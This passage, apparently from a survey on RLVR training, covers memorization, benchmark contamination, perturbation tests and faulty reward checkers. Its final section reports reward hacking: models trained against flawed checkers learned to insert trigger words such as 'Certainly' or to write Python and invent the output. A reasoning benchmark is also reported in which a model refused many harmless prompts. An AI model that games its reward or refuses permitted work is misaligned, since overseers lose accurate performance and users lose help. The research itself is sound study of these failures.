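Memorization and reasoning can grow together because the memorization score is the fraction of all training puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after they are changed. For example, a model might solve 400 of 1,000 training puzzles early on and still solve 160 of them after they are changed. Its score is 0.24, and 60% of its solutions fail when the puzzle changes. Later it solves 950, and still solves 500 of them after the change. The score has risen to 0.45, but only 47% of its solutions now fail. Llama3-8B showed this pattern during training. *Memory Dial* (2026) found something similar with a training method that makes memorization adjustable. Setting memorization to the maximum made little difference to accuracy on unseen items.

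Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to distinguish 200 true statements about a puzzle from 200 false ones. In the middle layers, the classifier was almost always right. However, they tested it on the same statements they had used to fit it, which can overstate the accuracy of a classifier with so many inputs. A more informative result is that the same method did much worse on the model before fine-tuning.

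Their experiment with wrong answers is harder to interpret. In each training puzzle's answer, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them. Llama3-8B still improved on test puzzles graded against correct answers. The researchers suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. However, if every number of reversals is equally likely, only 40% of the roles in a five-person puzzle remain correct on average, and the most likely single answer is the one with every role reversed, which appears in one puzzle in five. A model that learned this pattern well would do worse on the test. GPT-4o-mini got worse on smaller puzzles after training on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, but it improved when at most half the answers were wrong. Llama3-8B's gains may have come partly from learning how to format an answer.

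Simple text features, such as word counts and length, can partly predict which puzzles a model has memorized. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on such features to separate puzzles the model still solved after they were changed from those it no longer solved. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier would tell them apart 63% of the time for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers alone and 79% of the time when the training included worked solutions, compared with 50% by chance.

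### Does RLVR memorize less?

RLVR doesn't show the model the stored answer, so the model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. On a two-person puzzle, blind guessing produces at least one correct answer in about 90% of groups of eight rollouts, as calculated earlier, but on an eight-person puzzle it does so in only 3%. If training returns to the same eight-person puzzle 100 times, the chance of at least one correct guess rises to 96%. Repetition therefore lets the model memorize individual puzzles under RLVR, though more slowly than under fine-tuning.

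In 2025 there was little evidence on whether this happens. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) noted that few researchers had studied memorization during reinforcement learning, and cited work that found very little of it.

*Logic-RL* (2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on knights and knaves puzzles, using the memorization score of Xie and colleagues. For the fine-tuning data, the researchers sampled outputs from the original model and kept the shortest correct one for each puzzle. Training on these outputs raised the memorization score quickly but improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly. At the same memorization score, the model trained by reinforcement learning was far more accurate on unseen puzzles.

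That comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning also learns from many more outputs. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems. RLVR raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on twelve tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct output per problem fell well short. Fine-tuning came close when it used as many correct outputs as RLVR had produced, about 39,000. It caught up when the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect outputs to match RLVR's total number of rollouts.

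So the amount of training data explains much of the difference in how well the skills transfer. But the best fine-tuned model, which beat the RLVR model, learned from a mixture in which 90% of the outputs came from a model already trained with RLVR, so fine-tuning was passing on what that model had learned through reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues measured performance on other tasks rather than memorization, so their results don't directly contradict those of *Logic-RL*.

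*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models can memorize problems during RLVR. The researchers trained models on as few as eight problems and recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum. On eight graph puzzles from Reasoning Gym, this took 29 steps for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 150 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

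| Model | Steps to near-maximum reward | Gain on Quantum Lock | Gain on Largest Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 points | 19.8 points |

The gains are on held-out puzzles, measured when the reward levelled off. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models memorize puzzles when their reward rises quickly and learn to solve them when it rises more slowly. These figures only partly support this conclusion, because Llama gained slightly more on one of the two tasks.

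Their experiment with corrupted answers is more convincing. They replaced up to 90% of the stored answers to some mathematics problems with wrong ones. The training reward of a Llama model followed nearly the same curve however many answers were wrong, but the model did worse on new problems once at least half were wrong. Correct solutions to the problems with wrong stored answers earned no reward, so the model must have learned many of the wrong answers individually, unless they happened to be mistakes it already tended to make.

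RLVR can also make a model retain false statements from its own reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements from rollouts that ended in the right answer. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and asked it again later in training. The models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often than before, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had corrected the statement later in the same rollout. The effect was generally stronger on questions with few correct rollouts, where GRPO reinforces each correct rollout most.

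These were questions of fact, but GRPO also reinforces false steps in rollouts that end with the right answer to a puzzle.

### Old benchmarks and new arithmetic

A model may have memorized a test before RLVR begins because developers train language models on internet text, which can include published test problems and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. Generated puzzles help avoid it because developers can create new ones after collecting the training text.

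In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used procedurally generated problems to examine surprising results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They first checked for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each problem.

| Model | Test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
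| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench was released after the Qwen2.5 models, so the contrast between the results on the two tests is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH-500 problems. Mathematical skill would not let a model reproduce the missing end of a problem word for word more than half the time.

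Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. When rewarded for correct answers, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually exceeded what the original model scored when only the best of 16 attempts at each problem counted. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

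The correct reward was not all-or-nothing, however. The answers have many decimal places, so exact matches were rare, and the researchers gave credit for being close. For an output a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant. One of their example problems has the answer 8586.0004. An output of 8600 is off by 14, so it loses the first half of the reward, but its relative error is only 0.16%, so it keeps nearly all of the second half and earns 0.499. A model can therefore collect almost half the reward by estimating well. The improvement is real, but the reward curve doesn't show how much of it came from exact calculation.

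### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with less and less meaningful ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues set out to explain the results.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The commonest answer in 64 outputs from the original model | 27.1 points |
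| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with probability 1/2 | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code while solving problems, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Starting every answer with a sentence about using Python raised the score to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points without any training. This makes the tendency a plausible cause of most of the improvement, though not all of it.

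Wu and colleagues argue instead that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers, since the gains disappeared on RandomCalculation, a set of new arithmetic problems. But unlike MATH-500, RandomCalculation has no word problems, so habits that help on one may not help on the other. A fairer comparison is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that every reward other than the correct one changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, whereas random rewards had raised the score on the 2024 competition by 10.2 points. This difference fits contamination better than habit alone, although such small tests give noisy results.

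Other work supports the idea that training can make memorized text easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on facts that contained no personal information. The share of memorized email addresses they could extract rose from 0.155 to 0.370.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorized answers. During training with wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model while the full text became less so, which did not happen with Llama. Copying activations from the trained model into the original one, particularly in layers 18 to 20, restored many of the newly correct answers. But Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training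 and right afterwards. A problem that the model newly solved by writing code would also meet that definition, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model changed than of why its answers improved.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the contamination account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This doesn't show that such gains can occur without contamination, because the researchers describe both the Llama base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains even though it may be contaminated, which suggests that contamination is not enough to produce them.

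Researchers also disagree about how random rewards can push a model in any direction, since their average effect should be zero. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper to attribute the push to GRPO's cap on each update, which typically stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20%. Wu and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with a token at a probability of 0.85, which can never reach the cap because a 20% rise would take it past 1, to 1.02. A token at 0.5 reaches the cap at 0.6. Updates that should cancel out therefore tend to favour what the model already does most often.

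In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, the cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved the results. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without the cap failed to reproduce the gains, but those runs varied greatly with the random seed. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, while accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that lack such biases.

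The apparent gain from training also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the chat formatting used in the usual tests, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to the baselines in several papers, including this one.

The two sides still disagree about how much of the gain came from stored answers and how much from habits, but neither thinks that random rewards taught the model mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* says in its revised abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the version presented at a 2026 conference, it recommends training with a meaningless reward as a control. Such a control would also be useful for generated puzzles, because new puzzles rule out stored answers but not gains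 from formatting or from a habit the model already had. One control run would not be enough, because GRPO's results vary so much with the seed.

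## Testing models with small changes to a puzzle

A perturbation is a small, controlled change to a puzzle with a known effect on the correct answer. Xie and colleagues changed one person's statement to see whether a model was repeating a memorized answer, and Helff and colleagues renamed trains to expose answers that just listed individual trains. A model that solves the original puzzle but not the altered one has some weakness. Identifying it is harder, because a change meant to affect one thing often affects others too.

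### Three kinds of change

Perturbations fall into three kinds, depending on how they should affect the answer. The puzzle about Zoey and Riley, whose answer is that Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage, can illustrate all three.

| Effect on the answer | Example | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | Call the two people Ana and Ben, or add that it is raining on the island | Ana is a fool and Ben is a sage |
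| It changes in a way a program can compute | Replace Riley's "or" with "and" | Zoey is a sage and Riley is a fool |
| The rules themselves change | Sages now lie and fools tell the truth | None, because all four assignments lead to a contradiction |

The last row shows how easily a small change can leave a puzzle with no solution.

If a model fails after a change that shouldn't affect the answer, something irrelevant was affecting its answer. The model may have memorized the original wording, or the new text may be harder to read. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. The accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the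 prompts, which lowers its score but isn't a reasoning error. When given several ordinary problems in one prompt, the open models also did worse on the last one, so the amount of text they had to write while decoding may explain part of their drop in accuracy.

When a small change to a puzzle alters its answer, a model that fails may be repeating the original answer. A tester can check this by counting how many of the wrong answers match it. If few do, the altered puzzle may be harder, perhaps because it has larger numbers or needs more steps.

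A failure after a rule change suggests that the model is following the usual rules instead of the printed ones, as with the knights who always lie. However, the model may also fail because unfamiliar rules are harder to apply, or because it takes an odd rule for a misprint. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, went further and made word problems unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. The four models tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably did this when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate an answer anyway when a problem rested on an impossible premise.

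The test also added instructions that conflicted with the task, such as a command to ignore part of it. Every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its own starting level at some strength of conflict. Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct, but a model that obeys the added command may have reasoned well and followed the wrong instruction.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each number a range, and sets conditions such as divisibility to ensure the answer is a whole number. The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000.

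Another variant adds a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
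|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesized that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

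### Noise and harder numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objected that most of the drops in score after names and numbers were changed could be due to chance. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's score on the new versions. When each model was tested separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better.

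Two of those four results, for the base versions of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, are doubtful for another reason. Each base model's published scores on the new questions are identical to those of its instruction-tuned version. This looks like a copying error, because the two versions differ on the original questions by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for nearly all the models they tested because they compared the average of the 50 new sets with the original score as if that score were exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap is 5.9 points, about 12 times the standard error of the average (0.48). But the original questions are also just one set of 100. Scores on the new sets have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the original score is about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a set would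 land that far from the average by chance about one time in eleven.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so any variation needs explaining. That argument is a good reason to look at which individual answers change, but it doesn't make an average drop more reliable or show that memorization caused the changes.

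The new numbers were also larger. The original question for the template printed in the paper has 14 bouncy balls and 62 toys in total. The template draws 85 to 200 balls and 100 to 500 toys, so it could never produce that question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that arithmetic errors alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points compared with more natural ranges.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the arithmetic was still easy. In Gemma2-9B's answers, 98.9% of the equations were right for GSM8K and 98.3% for the new versions. If a solution has four equations and any error makes the final answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points. The actual drop was about 8 points, so arithmetic seems to explain some of the drop for this model, but not most of it.

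Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a significant change in eight models. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in four. That leaves a real effect in some older models, though much less than the original paper claimed.

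Letting models write code has had mixed results. Długosz and colleagues found no significant link between larger numbers and errors when prompts asked for a Python function. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a method using Python for the arithmetic was the least robust of those tested on GSM-Symbolic. Both results can be right, because Python prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't correct a misreading of the question.

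### Was the extra clause really irrelevant?

Neither noise nor larger numbers can explain the drop from the added clause. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant in every model. The main doubt is whether the clauses were irrelevant. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, the solver must work out how much more some loaves cost than some muffins if the buyers intend to give a few of each away. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the condition was included for a reason.

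*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test of this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with added clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the scores fell about as much as in the original paper. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added clause was irrelevant, and it found that only 117 of 945 were. On those questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

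This test used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model's drop must have disappeared because of the choice of clauses, not because models improved. But the filter may have removed more than ambiguity, since a clause that GPT-5.5 readily recognizes as irrelevant is probably also easy for other models to ignore. A second judge model approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, which shows how uncertain these judgments are. The drop was insignificant with either selection, but human judgments of the clauses would be better evidence.

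Weaker models still have trouble with these questions. Golsefid found that irrelevant or excess text hurt GPT-4o-mini but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that small open models, including Qwen3-4B, scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, even after training meant to improve their reasoning.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A test can also go wrong when it makes puzzles larger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing, in which no actor may be near another actor's agent unless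 their own agent is there too.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers, again at Apple, concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that some of the river crossings were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the checker had marked every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

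In the reply, Lawsen also blamed limits on output length, but this argument is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, which take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this in a corrected version and argued instead that models choose to stop early. In a small number of trials, models wrote correct programs for 15 disks, but a program for such a famous puzzle is easy to recall, and writing it is a different task from carrying out every move.

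Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they maintain that their conclusion stands. Most models failed river crossings with only three pairs, which have an 11-move solution. With eight Hanoi disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which is too early to be due to a length limit or a decision to stop.

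The way accuracy collapses as disks are added is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy would collapse even if the model stayed equally reliable on every move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time and eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time. But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

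*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Both sides were therefore partly right about the models of 2025, which are no longer current.

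### Designing a fair comparison

These disputes suggest several precautions. The tester should give each original puzzle and its altered form to the same model with the same settings. A solver should recompute the answer to every altered puzzle and reject any puzzle that has no solution, or that has more than one when the checker accepts only one. The output limit should leave ample room for the longest correct answer.

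The original and changed versions of a puzzle should also be equally difficult. For word problems, this means similar numbers and the same count of steps. For logic puzzles, the work done by a conventional solver is a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, counted how many times MiniSat had to guess a variable's value. It also helps to make the same change to puzzles the model can't have seen. If accuracy falls by 9 points on puzzles from the training set and by 8 on new ones, the change probably made the puzzles harder, and memorization explains little of the drop.

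Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs with these results:

| | Altered form solved | Altered form failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 100 | 30 |
| **Original failed** | 12 | 58 |

Accuracy falls from 65% to 56%, a difference of 18 puzzles or 9 points. The 158 pairs in which both forms had the same result say nothing about which form is harder. If the change made no difference on average, each of the other 42 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 or more heads in 42 tosses is

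P = [C(42,30) + C(42,31) + … + C(42,42)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.004

Here C(42,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. Doubling the probability to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.008. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is good evidence of a real drop, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 3 to 15 points. Comparing 65% with 56% without accounting for the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.07 and could miss the effect.

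In 12 pairs, the model solved only the changed version, which suggests that some answers change for no systematic reason. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model had memorized the 30 puzzles it solved only in the original form. The memorization score described earlier has this weakness, since it would count all 30 and ignore the 12.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If they came from 20 templates with ten pairs each, one awkward template could produce much of the difference. The tester should then estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single pairs, as Długosz and colleagues did. Repeating the test with several generator seeds shows whether the result depends on a particular draw of puzzles. Sampling several answers to each puzzle shows how often the model's answer varies without any change to the puzzle.

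Testing many perturbations also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten kinds of harmless change and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005, and the result above would no longer be significant. Small drops take more pairs to detect. If about 21% of pairs had different results, as here, detecting a 5-point drop with 80% probability would take about 660 pairs.

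### What a pass establishes

A model that passes a test with new names or reordered statements can cope with those changes, but it may have memorized the answer, which the changes leave the same. It may also not be reasoning at all, since a model that answers "satisfiable" to every formula is consistent too. Changes that alter the answer rule out both explanations if the model solves both the original and the changed puzzle in most pairs.

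Even then, a model may rely on cues in the generator's templates. It may also have been trained on the kinds of changes the test makes, especially if the templates are public, as those of GSM-Symbolic are. New rules, larger puzzles and puzzles from another generator are harder to train for in advance.

Finding no significant drop does not show that there is none. With 117 pairs, the margin of error would be about 4 points even if only 5% of answers changed in either direction by chance. A tester who wants to claim that a model is robust should therefore decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and collect enough pairs to rule it out.

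## What checker errors do to training

Some checker errors only slow a model's learning, while others lead it to stop solving the puzzles altogether. The effect depends mostly on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

Egashira and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones. When errors are random, the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong output and equally likely to reject any right one. Systematic errors depend on some property of the puzzle or the output. The checker described earlier made systematic errors because it accepted any output containing "Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a sage".

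Random checker errors do not depend on how an answer is written, so their rates stay the same throughout training. The rates of systematic errors can change a great deal as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let f₊ be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts) and f₋ the false-negative rate (the share of right outputs that it rejects). If the errors are random, a right output earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊. The difference between them is

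J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that ignores the output has a J of 0.

J also scales the signal that the model learns from. Suppose a share c of the rollouts for a puzzle are right. The average reward is then c(1 − f₋) + (1 − c)f₊, which simplifies to f₊ + Jc. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which on average leaves

- for a right output: (1 − f₋) − (f₊ + Jc) = J(1 − c)
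- for a wrong output: f₊ − (f₊ + Jc) = −Jc

With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J.

For example, suppose a model solves a puzzle in a quarter of its rollouts, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of right ones. J is then 0.5. The table shows average values for a large group of rollouts.

| | Perfect checker | Checker with random errors |
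|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right output | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reward for a wrong output | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reward over all outputs | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Right output, minus the average | +0.75 | +0.375 |
| Wrong output, minus the average | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.433 | 0.468 |
| Advantage of a right output | +1.73 | +0.80 |
| Advantage of a wrong output | −0.58 | −0.27 |

The advantages fall by slightly more than half because the errors also raise the standard deviation.

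Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict how accuracy changes during GRPO training. In their simplified model, accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, doesn't change if J is zero and falls towards zero if J is negative. As long as J is positive, checker errors affect how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with an error-free checker.

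That estimate leaves out the standard deviation, which matters more as the model improves. With the error rates in the example, the full formula predicts that learning is about 2.2 times slower than with a perfect checker when the model is right 25% of the time, 3.2 times slower at 90% and 9 times slower at 99%. With a perfect checker, GRPO penalizes each remaining mistake more heavily as mistakes become rare, but false negatives keep the standard deviation high and remove most of that increase. Training that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore end at a lower accuracy, even if the model would have caught up eventually.

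Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But accuracy didn't depend on J alone. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that at a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. With clean rewards, it reached 20.8%.

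### Rewarding a single word

To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues used Reasoning Gym's decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with an algorithm closely related to GRPO. At each step, the model generated four rollouts for each of 64 new puzzles. Each run used a correct checker with one fault added, so the researchers could track the true reward as well as the training reward.

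They sorted the faulty runs into three patterns:

- **Delay:** the true reward rises more slowly than with a clean checker but ends up at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** the true reward rises and then stops well short of that level.
- **Collapse:** the true reward eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new puzzles after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
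|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong outputs at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right outputs at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right outputs that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

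The random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, although J was only 0.5. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct outputs, and did not catch up within 500 steps.

When "Certainly" earned the reward, the models began their answers with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. Soon nearly every rollout earned the reward, so learning stopped. Qwen could still do the sums, but it had stopped becoming more reliable. At least one of its 16 attempts was right on 90.0% of the puzzles, compared with 91.0% after clean training. Its score of 64.3% is also a smaller gain than it may seem, because the untrained model scored 53.3% with less random sampling.

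Rewarding "python" had a very different effect. The models wrote a short program, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution, and made up its output because they couldn't run it. In one example, the program correctly translated the sum above, but the model gave the answer as −33.054 instead of 79.637. Writing code isn't harmful in itself, since it was associated with better answers in the work on random rewards by Shao and colleagues. It was harmful here because the models made up the result of long decimal arithmetic.

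No one could have predicted this collapse from J. The checker never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 − f₊, which can't be negative. J also started close to 1, because few outputs contained "python" at first. The formula treats all wrong outputs as equally likely to earn the reward, but here those containing "python" always earned it, and the model could learn to write them.

### What separates a plateau from a collapse

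Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. They calculate each rollout's advantage using the true reward and average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. A positive value means rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other rollouts.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29, and each incorrect one has −0.77. If the trigger appears in one correct rollout and one incorrect one, its conditional advantage is +0.26. If it appears only in two incorrect ones, its conditional advantage is −0.77.

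To test the idea, they looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a checker that accepted any output containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
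| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive value are part of normal solutions, so the model learned to use them while doing the sums, and training plateaued. "Reason step by" had a negative value and comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative value but was rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums without it.

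The predictor's two factors, conditional advantage and initial frequency, work better when treated separately. The sign of the conditional advantage suggests whether exploiting a trigger would lead to a plateau or a collapse. When the sign is negative, the trigger's initial frequency affects whether the model exploits it at all. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them. Gupta and Joshi describe the predictor as the product of the two, which doesn't fit these examples. The product is +0.033 for "to the result" and −0.008 for "let me verify", yet the "let me verify" run ended with the higher true reward.

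The researchers say that rare triggers with a negative value fade because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. That can't be the whole explanation, because training uses the faulty checker, which always rewards them. More likely, the model learns to do the sums first, and once most of its ordinary outputs earn the reward, using the trigger adds little reward.

Results with less reliable triggers support this. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and trained nearly as well as with a clean checker. A right answer earned the reward every time, so it was the better option. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

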